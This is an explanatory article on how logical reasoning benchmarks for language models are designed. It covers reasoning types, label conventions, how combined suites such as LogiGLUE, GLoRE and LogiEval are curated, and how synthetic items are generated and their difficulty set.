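# Benchmark design for logical reasoning in language models: how curation choices change difficulty and what a general benchmark must cover

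## What does a logical reasoning benchmark test?

A logical reasoning benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, used to measure whether a language model (a program such as GPT-4, trained to predict text) can draw inferences from written statements. Each question, together with its context and correct answer, is an *item*. The correct answers together form the *answer key*, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of items on which its answer matches the key. For some items, the model has to work out what must be true if the statements are true. For others, it has to find what would explain the statements or what general rule they support. Ideally, each item contains all the information needed to answer it, so that knowledge of law or chemistry gives a model no advantage.

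### Premises, conclusions and labels

The *premises* of an argument are the statements it starts from, and the *conclusion* is the statement drawn from them. An argument is *valid* if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true, and in that case the premises *entail* the conclusion. A valid argument can have false premises. "All cats are reptiles" and "Fae is a cat" entail "Fae is a reptile", so a model that rejects this inference has failed a logic test, even though cats are not reptiles. A valid argument whose premises are also true is called *sound*. Many benchmarks consist of synthetic items, which are written by a program. Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards LOGIGLUE* that the arguments in most of these are valid but may not be sound, because the program makes up its rules without regard for the world.

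Premises can also entail that a statement is false, or leave its truth undetermined, so many benchmarks use three labels. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of short stories by human writers, includes an example about turkeys. Its premises are that there are six types of wild turkey, that Tom is a wild turkey, and that Tom is none of the first five types. The sixth type is Ocellated, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because Eastern is one of the first five types. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey.

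The label Unknown makes sense only under the *open-world assumption*, which leaves a statement undecided if the premises neither prove nor disprove it. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything unprovable counts as false. People read train timetables this way, assuming that there is no 3 a.m. train if none is listed. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) used the closed-world assumption for its RuleTaker dataset. In one item, Bob is big and round, and anyone young and round is kind. Nothing shows that Bob is young, so the correct label for "Bob is kind" is False. Under the open-world assumption, it would be Unknown. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) later released the data in both versions. A model that answers "cannot tell" about Bob is right in one version and wrong in the other, even if its reasoning is the same, so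 curators have to tell the model which assumption applies.

### Deduction, abduction and induction

Sheng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models*, put the three classical types of reasoning into one notation. Let F and G be properties and let *a* be an individual. A *rule* has the form ∀x (F(x) → G(x)), or "everything that is F is also G". A *fact* is a known statement about an individual, such as F(*a*), and a *hypothesis* is a statement about an individual that the reasoner wants to establish. The types differ in which of these the reasoner starts with.

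| Type | Given | Inferred | Formula | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and fact | hypothesis | ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) and F(a) ⟹ G(a) | yes |
| Abduction | rule and observed fact | hypothesis that would explain the fact | ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) and G(a) ⟹ F(a) | no |
| Induction | facts about particular cases | rule | F(a) and G(a) ⟹ ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) | no |

Now let F be "is a vumpus" and G be "is a zumpus". The word "vumpus" was chosen because nobody knows anything about vumpuses.

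In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every vumpus is a zumpus and Sam is a vumpus, then Sam is a zumpus. Logicians call this step *modus ponens*.

Suppose a reasoner knows that every vumpus is a zumpus and observes that Sam is a zumpus. By abduction, the reasoner can infer that Sam may be a vumpus, since that would explain the observation, though Sam may be a zumpus for some other reason. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), presents the logical form that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this kind of inference: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would not be surprising; so there is reason to suspect A.

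For induction, suppose Sam, Polly and Rex are each both a vumpus and a zumpus. A reasoner might infer that every vumpus is a zumpus. The formula for induction needs only one such individual, though in practice a reasoner wants many, and a single vumpus that was not a zumpus would disprove the rule.

The correct answer to an item can depend on which type of reasoning the curators intend to test. For example, suppose the context is "Every vumpus is a zumpus. Sam is a zumpus." and the statement is "Sam is a vumpus." In an abductive item, the statement is the right answer. In a deductive item under the open-world assumption, the statement is Unknown, and a model that marks it True commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Under the closed-world assumption, it is False.

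Abduction also covers two rather different skills, generating candidate explanations and selecting the best one. Salimi and colleagues draw this distinction and find that benchmarks more often test selection. Tafjord and colleagues tested a strict form of generation. The model gets a set of rules and facts and a statement that does not follow from them, and it must supply one missing fact that would make the statement follow. With the vumpus rule and the target "Sam is a zumpus", the missing fact is "Sam is a vumpus".

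The types overlap more than the table suggests. Salimi and colleagues compare them on three properties: whether new information can overturn a conclusion, whether adding premises can undo an inference, and whether the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. Abduction and induction are identical on all three, and philosophers still dispute whether they are distinct. Deduction is not always easy to separate from the other types either. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) classed the questions in *LogiQA*, a dataset drawn from China's civil service examination, as deductive. But one question gives an argument about textile workers and dormitories and asks for its missing premise, which looks very much like the abduction task in ProofWriter. Luo and colleagues class LogiQA as "mixed". Some curators add a fourth type, analogical reasoning, which applies a conclusion about one situation to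 a similar one.

### Why the words are invented

A model can answer an item about cats and carnivores from memory. To control for this, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built the PrOntoQA dataset with contexts that agree with the real world, contradict it or describe fictional kinds of things. The GPT-3 models of the time could carry out single deduction steps even in the fictional contexts, but they had trouble choosing when several valid steps were available and only one led to the answer. They chose wrongly much less often when the context matched the real world. Sheng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 did better on their realistic items than on their simple items about fictional creatures, even though the realistic items had longer contexts and a far larger vocabulary. They suspect that the model was drawing on common sense.

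The same concern applies to exam questions. *DivLogicEval* (2025), which presents a benchmark with deliberately counterintuitive content, objects that LogiQA and ReClor, a similar set from American admission tests, let models rely on knowledge from training, so a rising score may reflect better common sense rather than better logic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites some direct evidence for this from the DivLogicEval team, who found that GPT-3.5 scored higher on ReClor and a later version of LogiQA when its prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

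### Four formats for one question

Luo and colleagues found that logical reasoning datasets mostly fall into four task formats. The deductive example in each format uses the premises "Every vumpus is a zumpus" and "Sam is a vumpus".

| Task format | Question | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which must be true? (A) Every zumpus is a vumpus. (B) Sam is not a zumpus. (C) Sam is a zumpus. (D) Sam is a wumpus. | C |
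| Free-form answer | Besides a vumpus, what is Sam? | a zumpus |
| Fact checking | Sam is a zumpus. True or false? | True |
| Natural language inference | Hypothesis: Sam is a zumpus. Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | Entailment |

Option A in the first row is a *distractor*, a wrong answer that looks relevant. It reverses the rule. In the last row, the hypothesis "Sam is not a zumpus" would be labeled contradiction and "Sam is a wumpus" would be labeled neutral, so entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond to True, False and Unknown. Label names vary between datasets. ConTRoL, a set of recruitment-exam questions described in *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), uses Correct, Incorrect and Can't Say.

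Natural language inference defines "entailment" more loosely than logic does. Clark and colleagues note that the field informally takes it to mean what "a person would typically infer" from a text, which allows unstated background knowledge and sometimes unsound steps. A strict logician and an ordinary reader can therefore disagree about a label without either making a mistake.

A few benchmarks require a proof, either alongside an answer or instead of one. In the dataset of Sheng and colleagues, the model must pick out the premises that support a given statement from a context that includes 10 to 20 irrelevant sentences. It gets credit only if its selection matches the key exactly. This prevents lucky guesses, but a model that adds one harmless extra premise gets none.

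### Training and testing

Before testing a model, researchers may *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on example items with their answers, often thousands of them. In *zero-shot testing*, they skip this training and give the model only instructions and the item. In *few-shot testing*, the prompt also includes a few solved examples.

After fine-tuning, the source of the test items matters a good deal. An *in-distribution test set* comes from the same source as the training items and is typically a random sample that the researchers set aside. A *leave-out test set* consists of whole datasets that the model never trained on, and it shows whether the model learned something that transfers. Sheng and colleagues ran a version of this comparison in which they withheld a type of reasoning instead of a dataset. Their smaller fine-tuned model, a version of Google's T5, trained only on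 deductive items and solved every deductive test item but only 9.8% of the abductive ones. Large models that saw only a few solved examples in the prompt were much less sensitive to the type of reasoning in those examples. Changing it generally moved their accuracy by no more than five points.

*Chain of thought* is the text of the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first elicited it by putting worked solutions in the prompt. A *reasoning model*, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o4-mini, has learned in training, often by trial and reward, to write a long chain of thought without such a prompt.

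### Difficulty as an error rate

For benchmark purposes, difficulty is better defined as a particular model's error rate under stated conditions than as a fixed property of an item, because the error rate can change greatly while the items stay the same. Jiang and Zhai wrote items that describe a queue of between 4 and 1,024 people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of these items correctly with its reasoning switched off and 99.9% at its high reasoning setting, so its error rate fell from 22.9% to 0.1% on the same items.

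Wording also affects accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" but kept the underlying orders the same, the accuracy of the older GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models improved.

Human difficulty also can't be used as a measure of difficulty for models. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on LogiEval, a benchmark of 6,235 questions from human examinations. Models solved some problems that most test-takers missed and failed others that most got right. The comparison used very small samples, so it shows that mismatches happen but not how common they are.

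### Conflicting results, 2020 to 2023

Much of this care about conditions dates from a few years when published results seemed to contradict one another. In 2020 Clark and colleagues reported 99% accuracy on RuleTaker and suggested that language models could be limited "soft theorem provers". The same year Liu and colleagues found that the best model scored 35.31% on LogiQA, against 86% for postgraduate students. On the harder part of FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 53.1%, which Schoelkopf and colleagues called slightly better than random.

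These figures came from very different tests. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned their model on tens of thousands of true-or-false items and tested it mostly on more items generated by the same program. LogiQA uses text written by professional examiners and gives four options per question. GPT-4 was given only a few solved examples before it had to choose among FOLIO's three labels. Even the near-perfect scores were open to doubt. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to near-perfect accuracy on simple logic problems, but it failed on problems of the same kind that were sampled differently. Luo and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the variety of benchmarks and task formats, and in response assembled LogiGLUE, a combined benchmark of 24 datasets.

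The models in those studies are now several generations old, and current models make few mistakes on many items of this sort. However, scores still vary by type of reasoning. When Liu and colleagues ran seven reasoning models on LogiEval in 2025, all seven scored between 79% and 81% overall, but o4-mini scored 90% on argument analysis and 55% on syllogisms.

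## How is a combined logical reasoning benchmark assembled?

A *combined benchmark* collects several datasets or exams and reports the results together. To build LogiGLUE, Luo and colleagues chose 24 datasets, labeled each one, split them into 10 for training and 14 for testing, and rewrote them all in a single format. Every step involved judgment calls, some of them doubtful.

### Choosing the 24 datasets

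Luo and colleagues wanted LogiGLUE's tasks to have answers that follow from the information in the item alone, so they left out spatial, mathematical and counterfactual reasoning, which often needs extra knowledge, such as how to do a calculation. Knowledge graph completion (predicting missing links in a database of facts) often requires induction, but they excluded it because most of it isn't in natural language. From what remained, they took the most widely studied datasets of the time. This makes scores easy to compare with published results, but it also means that LogiGLUE's coverage depends on what the field had studied most.

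The 24 datasets come from about 16 sources, so they are less varied than 24 separate datasets would be. BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, supplies two of them, and so does bAbi, a set of toy reading exercises from 2015. Several others are sections or later editions of the same release.

Licenses also limit what a curator can redistribute. LogiQA, the kinship dataset CLUTRR and the inference dataset ANLI allow only non-commercial use, and so does LogiGLUE as a whole.

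### Labeling type, format and source

Luo and colleagues give each dataset one label for reasoning type and one for task format, and mark whether it is synthetic. The table counts the datasets by these labels.

| Reasoning type | Training half | Left-out half | Marked synthetic | Marked not synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Abduction | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
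| Induction | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 24 |

More than half of the datasets are deductive. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because programs can produce deductive items from templates, while large inductive and abductive datasets are harder to make.

Reasoning type and task format are also correlated in LogiGLUE. All four inductive datasets require free-form answers, and all seven fact-checking datasets are deductive. If a model does badly on the inductive datasets, the cause might be the induction or the lack of options to choose from, and LogiGLUE can't separate the two.

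Some of the labels are also wrong, or at least debatable. Luo and colleagues mark PrOntoQA, the dataset about fictional kinds of things, as not synthetic, although a program writes it. According to the LogiEval paper by Liu and colleagues, the program creates a small hierarchy of concepts, searches it for a proof, and translates the proof into English. *LogicTrack* (2026) also classes PrOntoQA as synthetic. The same error seems to affect BIG-bench's logical deduction task, which asks for the order of objects in a row, since Jiang and Zhai describe its problems as generated at several sizes. Correcting both labels raises the number of synthetic datasets from 11 to 13 of the 24, including 8 of the 14 left-out datasets. The labels need these corrections before anyone uses them to compare synthetic with human-written items.

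The induction label is even more doubtful. Two of the four inductive datasets come from CLUTRR, whose items are short stories about families. In one example, Timothy goes hunting with his son James, who has a brother named John, and the model must say how Timothy and John are related. Luo and colleagues call this inductive because a model can learn from many such stories that brothers have the same father. That is reasonable for a model that trains on thousands of them. But a model that already knows what a brother is and has not trained on CLUTRR only has to apply the rule, which is deduction with an unstated premise.

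bAbi raises a similar doubt. To illustrate mistakes on the inductive datasets, Luo and colleagues print a bAbi item which states, among other things, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Gertrude is a wolf. It then asks what Gertrude is afraid of. This is plain *modus ponens*.

Format labels can also be arguable. αNLI is listed as natural language inference, but it is a two-option multiple-choice test in which the model picks the explanation that better connects a pair of observations.

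### Splitting training from testing

The 10 training datasets contain 518,333 items, of which 64% come from ANLI and αNLI and only 1,004 come from FOLIO. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one model, LogiT5, on all ten, they weighted the sampling so that ANLI and αNLI would not dominate the training.

The left-out half has 54,074 items, but its coverage outside deduction is thin. It has one abductive dataset, with 4,864 items, and three inductive datasets, with 10,100, 5,000 and 32 items. The smallest is a BIG-bench task on logical arguments, where a single item changes the score by about three percentage points.

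The left-out half is also less separate from the training half than its name suggests. RuleBERT-Union, a fact-checking dataset whose rules are weighted by reliability, appears in both. The two portions can't be interchangeable, because LogiT5 scored 99% on the test items from the training half and 62% on those from the left-out half. Still, a dataset that a model has trained on is not left out in the usual sense.

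Five other left-out datasets have close relatives in the training half:

- The training half has the animal section of AbductionRules, and the left-out half has its section on people.
- CLUTRR is split in the same way, into a "robust" section for training and a "systematic" one for testing.
- LogiQA 2.0 is the successor to LogiQA.
- Bird-Electricity belongs to ProofWriter, according to the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues.
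- NatlLang is apparently ProofWriter's set of rules that crowd workers paraphrased.

Together with RuleBERT-Union, these make up 6 of the 14 left-out datasets and 67% of the left-out items. Such pairs are useful for testing whether a model can handle new wording or a new subject, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned to reason in general, since the rules and question style may be much the same. The only left-out abductive dataset is one of the six, so LogiGLUE has no independent test of abduction.

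### Converting everything to one format

Luo and colleagues turned every item into a *sequence-to-sequence* task, in which the model receives one string of text and must produce another. For multiple choice, fact checking and natural language inference, the input contains a context, a question and the answer options. In fact checking, the statement replaces the question and the options are true and false. In natural language inference, the options are the three usual labels. Free-form items have no options. The output is always the text of the answer, such as "a zumpus", "True" or "Entailment" for the vumpus items in the previous section.

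They print in full one converted item from WinoLogic, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. The context is a remark that someone can't cut down a tree with an axe because "it is too thick". The question line contains a proposed explanation of why "it" means the tree, and the options are False and True. For large models without fine-tuning, the prompt ends by telling the model to use only the context and to think step by step.

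With one format, a single model can train on all the datasets at once, and adding a new dataset later takes little work. However, the conversion throws some things away:

- **Third labels.** The conversion rule gives fact checking only two options, true and false. FOLIO counts as fact checking, and its original key has a third label, Unknown.
- **Proofs.** ProofWriter comes with proofs and with the missing-fact task from the previous section. In LogiGLUE, it is only a fact-checking dataset.
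- **World assumptions.** The prompt that Luo and colleagues print has no line telling the model whether an unprovable statement counts as false or as unknown.

Requiring a particular string also creates a scoring problem, because fine-tuned models learn to give the expected string but chat models write sentences. Luo and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model from Meta, scored poorly at first but improved once they used ConceptNet, a database of related words, to accept synonyms, so some of its early errors were only differences in wording.

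### GLoRE: testing without training

*GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) combines 12 datasets, with 72,848 items in total, for testing only. It keeps three formats: five datasets are multiple choice, four are natural language inference, and three are yes-or-no questions (one of these also allows "neutral"). The multiple-choice datasets, which include LogiQA 2.0 in both English and Chinese, all come from examinations. Two of the yes-or-no datasets, RuleTaker and ProofWriter, are synthetic.

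GLoRE also covers some topics that LogiGLUE lacks. NaN-NLI tests negation that applies to only part of a clause. HELP tests *monotonicity*, which determines when replacing a word with a more specific or more general one keeps a true sentence true. For example, "Every dog barks" entails "Every poodle barks", but "Some dog barks" does not entail "Some poodle barks".

GLoRE's datasets vary widely in size. HELP has 35,891 items, 49% of the total, while AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test, has 230. GLoRE's headline average weights each dataset equally, so HELP doesn't dominate the result, but AR-LSAT's 230 puzzles count as much as HELP's 35,891 inferences.

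The imbalance arises partly because the curators took different portions of different datasets. They took HELP's training set as test data. For ReClor, they used the 500 development items, because the answers to the official test set are not public. From ConTRoL, they kept only the 805 items that involve logical reasoning.

When a benchmark reuses public questions and answers, a model may have already seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues added LogiQA22, a set of 1,354 questions from the 2022 Chinese civil service examinations, which they collected after the release of ChatGPT. Five of the co-authors answered 150 of these questions to provide a human baseline, but it is unclear how well they represent people in general.

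GLoRE doesn't label questions by reasoning type, so its results can show that a model does better on ReClor than on HELP, but not whether the model is better at abduction than at deduction. It also has no training set, so researchers can't use it to compare ways of fine-tuning across datasets, which was one of LogiGLUE's two purposes. However, it takes few resources to run on any new model, and it includes questions from real exams taken by people.

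GLoRE's curators call it a living project and intend to keep adding datasets. This helps keep it current but makes older scores hard to interpret. The count is 17 in the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues, which shares its lead author with GLoRE, and an average over 17 datasets is not directly comparable with an earlier average over 12.

### LogiEval: examinations only

For LogiEval, Liu and colleagues collected questions directly from examinations instead of combining existing datasets. The sources include the Chinese civil service examination, admission tests for law and business schools, an Indian bank recruitment test, and IQ and aptitude tests. They took the questions from public practice materials and kept each in its original language, English or Chinese, to avoid translation errors. Many items include the share of human test-takers who answered correctly and an explanation of the answer.

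The items fall into ten kinds of question. Some of these are rare in research datasets, such as odd one out and artificial language, where the test-taker works out a code from examples. Textual entailment has 3,402 of the 6,235 items, while essential part, where the test-taker identifies a necessary component of something, has 55.

Unlike LogiGLUE, LogiEval labels the reasoning type of each item separately. This is an improvement for exam questions, because LogiQA and ReClor could only be labeled "mixed" in LogiGLUE. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, first proposed one of four types for each item. Three human annotators then reviewed each proposal and decided by majority vote. LogiEval has 3,681 deductive, 1,214 inductive, 961 abductive and 379 analogical items.

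It is unclear how reliable these labels are. The annotators saw a proposed answer before giving their own, which may have nudged them towards agreement. The paper's appendix reports substantial agreement between annotators (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But its instructions are for judging whether a conclusion is valid, invalid or uncertain, not whether an item is deductive or abductive. It also requires annotators to be native English speakers and does not mention Chinese, although the benchmark is in both languages. Either the appendix describes a different annotation task or the labels were made using the wrong instructions.

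The totals don't quite match either. The test and development sets add up to 6,239 items, while the ten question types add up to 6,245. These gaps are too small to affect any score, but they suggest that nobody checked the final files against the tables.

LogiEval uses only examinations, which gives it varied, professionally written questions and a record of how people did on them. But its curators can't control the questions as they could if a program generated them, for example by producing the same question with two more inference steps. LogiEval also tests only the ability to choose among options.

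### Suites from 2024 to 2026

Since then, curators have mostly moved away from collecting everything that counts as logic. *KOR-Bench* and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* are both fixed sets of questions, but they were built in different ways. For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) had people write 25 rules for each of five categories (operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual stories) and ten questions for each rule, giving 1,250 items split equally among the categories. They altered the rules so that they were unlikely to appear in a model's training data, and used language models only to check quality and filter by difficulty. The equal split avoids the imbalance of the older suites, but only one of the five categories is labelled logic, and each rule has only ten questions.

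*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) mixes human-written and generated material. It replaces each of the 23 tasks in an older suite, BIG-Bench Hard, with a more difficult one. At least ten of the new tasks come from or extend earlier datasets, ranging from cartoon captions to puzzles about who is lying. Others are new, such as one in which the model must repair a table that a faulty program has damaged. Each task has 200 items, except one with 120, for a total of 4,520.

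Each task in the suite has a list of skills, such as "many-hop reasoning" or "going against strong prior", rather than a single type. The lists describe the tasks better than single labels would, but they make it harder to extract a score for deduction alone. They include deduction and induction but not abduction. They also include understanding humor and sarcasm, so the suite tests general reasoning and its overall score is not a logic score.

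*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed items with over 100 programs that generate problems in logic, algebra, games and other areas, together with programs that check the answers. The problems are new each time, so a model can't have memorized them, and users can set the difficulty. A score means little without the difficulty settings, since OpenAI's o3-mini lost 25.6 points on the algorithmic tasks between the easy and hard settings.

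Generated suites also need checking. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, audited their own 50 generators and three other collections, including Reasoning Gym. They found subtle cases in which the generated problem, its wording, its answer and the scoring did not agree. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, had AI agents write the generators, expanding 400 task families to 953. To catch ambiguous problems, they gave other agents the text without the hidden data behind it, and kept a problem only if enough of them reached the expected answer. They made their problems for training, but a benchmark could use the same check.

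The closest recent relative of LogiGLUE is *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which combines 27 datasets that test only abduction, while LogiGLUE has four that test it. *AbductionBench* includes a task or subset only if it asks for a hypothesis that explains some observations, so part of a dataset can qualify. It leaves out anything that current models had saturated or that duplicated another choice. Dropping saturated datasets matters more than it did in 2023. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three leading models scored within 1.5 points of one another on FOLIO, one of LogiGLUE's components.

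Salimi and colleagues also ran some datasets in more than one format. For example, they presented the αNLI items as single-choice questions, as questions where several answers may be right, and as requests to write an explanation. The observations stay the same, so a difference in score reflects the format. LogiGLUE's design doesn't allow this comparison. However, Salimi and colleagues tested only 50 records per dataset, so each record accounts for two percentage points of the score. Their medical and cybersecurity tasks also reward specialist knowledge, which LogiGLUE was designed to exclude.

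| Suite | Size | Origin of items | Labels for reasoning type | For training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiGLUE | 24 datasets | programs, crowd workers, experts, exams | one per dataset | yes |
| GLoRE | 12 datasets, 72,848 items | exams, research datasets, programs | none | no |
| LogiEval | 6,235 items | exams | one per item | no |
| KOR-Bench | 1,250 items | mostly written by hand | none, five categories of rule | no |
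| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23 tasks, 4,520 items | existing datasets and new constructions | several skills per task | no |
| Reasoning Gym | over 100 generators | programs | none, grouped by subject | yes |
| AbductionBench | 27 datasets, 50 records tested from each | existing datasets, some adapted | all abduction, split into generation and selection | no |

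## How are synthetic items generated, and what sets their difficulty?

Most synthetic logic items come from *reverse construction*, in which a program starts with a small piece of formal logic, works out the answer, and then turns the logic into English. Exam writers, by contrast, start with a text. Because the program controls the logic, curators can specify a proof of exactly five steps or a puzzle with a million possible arrangements. These settings affect accuracy, but which one matters most depends on the model.

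### The generation algorithm

Clark and colleagues generated RuleTaker in five steps:

1. The program picks a few names and attributes from small pools and combines them at random into facts and rules. Using only a few at a time makes it likelier that some rules will apply to some facts.
2. It computes everything that follows by *forward chaining*: it applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.
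3. If no conclusion needs as many steps as the curators want, the program throws the rule base away and starts again.
4. It picks statements to ask about, some provable and some not.
5. It turns everything into English with templates such as "If … then …" and "All … people are …".

Here is a cut-down version of a rule base that Clark and colleagues print. X stands for anyone, and ∧ means "and".

| | Symbols | English |
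|---|---|---|
| Fact | is(Bob, Big) | Bob is big. |
| Fact | is(Bob, Round) | Bob is round. |
| Fact | is(Alan, Rough) | Alan is rough. |
| Fact | is(Alan, Young) | Alan is young. |
| Rule 1 | is(X, Big) → is(X, Rough) | Big people are rough. |
| Rule 2 | is(X, Young) ∧ is(X, Round) → is(X, Kind) | If someone is young and round then they are kind. |
| Rule 3 | is(X, Round) ∧ is(X, Big) → is(X, Blue) | If someone is round and big then they are blue. |
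| Rule 4 | is(X, Rough) → is(X, Green) | All rough people are green. |

On the first pass, rule 1 makes Bob rough, rule 3 makes Bob blue and rule 4 makes Alan green. On the second pass, rule 4 makes Bob green because he is now rough. The third pass adds nothing, so the program stops. Rule 2 never applies, because nobody is both young and round.

The program can now ask whether Bob is green, and it knows that the answer is True. The proof is:

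Bob is big → Bob is rough (rule 1) → Bob is green (rule 4)

*Reasoning depth* is the number of inference steps needed to reach the answer, so this item has depth 2. "Bob is big" would have depth 0, since the model only has to look it up. The proof uses three of the eight sentences, and the other five are distractors. Full RuleTaker items typically have 15 to 20 sentences, and a proof needs one to six of them.

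For every depth from 0 up to the target, the program generates one question about a provable statement (True) and one about the negation of another (False). It then adds the same number of questions about statements it could not prove. Under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, if "Bob is kind" can't be proved, it is False and "Bob is not kind" is True. Half of all the answers are True, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

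Tafjord and colleagues reused this design for ProofWriter and released all the proofs along with the items. Some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Because a provable statement can have many proofs, Clark and colleagues define its depth by the shallowest one.

### Building the proof first

Producing rule bases and discarding them until one is deep enough is simple but wasteful. A generator can instead build the proof first and fill in the rest of the rule base around it.

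Saparov and He generated PrOntoQA with a program that creates a chain of 3 to 10 kinds of things, such as cat, carnivore and mammal. The program picks a starting kind, states that some individual belongs to it, and moves up the chain for the required number of steps. Each step is one use of *modus ponens*.

Chains like this also need distractors to block shortcuts. Suppose the context contains "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. If no other sentence mentions being herbivorous, a model can answer True by matching words. Adding a sentence that says some unrelated kind *is* herbivorous removes the clue. Saparov and He added distractor sentences for this reason.

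*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines rules with arithmetic. A rule might say that if Ana advises Ben, Ben's score is three times Ana's age minus 9. The program first picks the question, such as Ben's score, and invents a rule that would produce an answer. To satisfy that rule's conditions, it either states facts or invents further rules, until the proof reaches the required depth. Then it adds distractors. After each new fact or rule, it runs forward chaining again to make sure that nobody's score has two different values.

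In the main LogiNumSynth datasets, every item has 15 facts and 15 rules, including distractors. A deeper proof uses more of them and leaves fewer distractors, so even in a generator with separate settings, changing one setting can also change another property of the item.

### Puzzles that need search

A solver can answer any RuleTaker item by applying every rule that fits until it reaches the answer, without guessing. Other generators produce puzzles in which the solver has to find an arrangement that satisfies many constraints at once.

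*ZebraLogic* (2025) uses grid puzzles with N houses and M features, such as the owner's nationality, pet and drink. No two houses share a value, and clues such as "the Swede lives next to the cat owner" leave only one solution. A program can make such a puzzle by filling in a grid, listing true clues about it, and removing clues as long as the puzzle still has only one solution.

The *search space* is the set of all ways to fill in the grid. With N houses and M features, each feature's values can be arranged in N! ways, so the search space has (N!)^M arrangements. Three houses with four features give (3!)^4 = 1,296 arrangements, and four houses with three features give (4!)^3 = 13,824, although both grids have twelve cells. Five houses with six features give about 3 trillion.

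The size of a puzzle's search space gives only a rough idea of the work involved because it ignores the clues. A large puzzle can be easy if the clues fix most of the cells directly.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, start from *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) problems. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Take three clauses about a party:

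(a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If a, b and c stand for Ana, Ben and Carl coming, the clauses mean that Ben comes only if Ana does, that Ben or Carl comes, and that Ana and Carl don't both come. Two of the eight possible guest lists work: Ana with Ben, or Carl alone. For SATBench, a program samples the formula and a language model writes the story around it.

Wei and colleagues adjust difficulty by changing the number of clauses, but more clauses do not always make a formula harder. Random formulas with three alternatives per clause are hardest for computer solvers at around 4.3 clauses per variable. Formulas with fewer clauses have many solutions, and when there are many more clauses, solvers find contradictions quickly.

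Rule bases can also encode search problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) proves that RuleTaker's simple language can express any SAT formula with three alternatives per clause. Deciding whether a rule base in that language is satisfiable is therefore NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Randomly sampling facts and rules is a poor way to find hard cases, so the paper instead converts random SAT formulas into RuleTaker's language.

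More puzzle generators have since appeared, partly because a program can check any proposed solution exactly. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists several, including Enigmata, which covers 36 puzzle families.

### What depth and size cost

Greater depth alone can leave a fine-tuned model's accuracy almost unchanged. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, each on items up to a different maximum depth. The table gives accuracy on RuleTaker's test items.

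| Depth of test item | Trained to depth 0 | To depth 1 | To depth 2 | To depth 3 | To depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The copy of the model trained on items up to depth 5 did slightly better at depth 5 than at depth 1. The copies trained only on shallow items did far worse than guessing on deep ones. The depth-0 copy had learned to label every statement false unless the context stated it, which fails on most deep questions because they are about provable facts.

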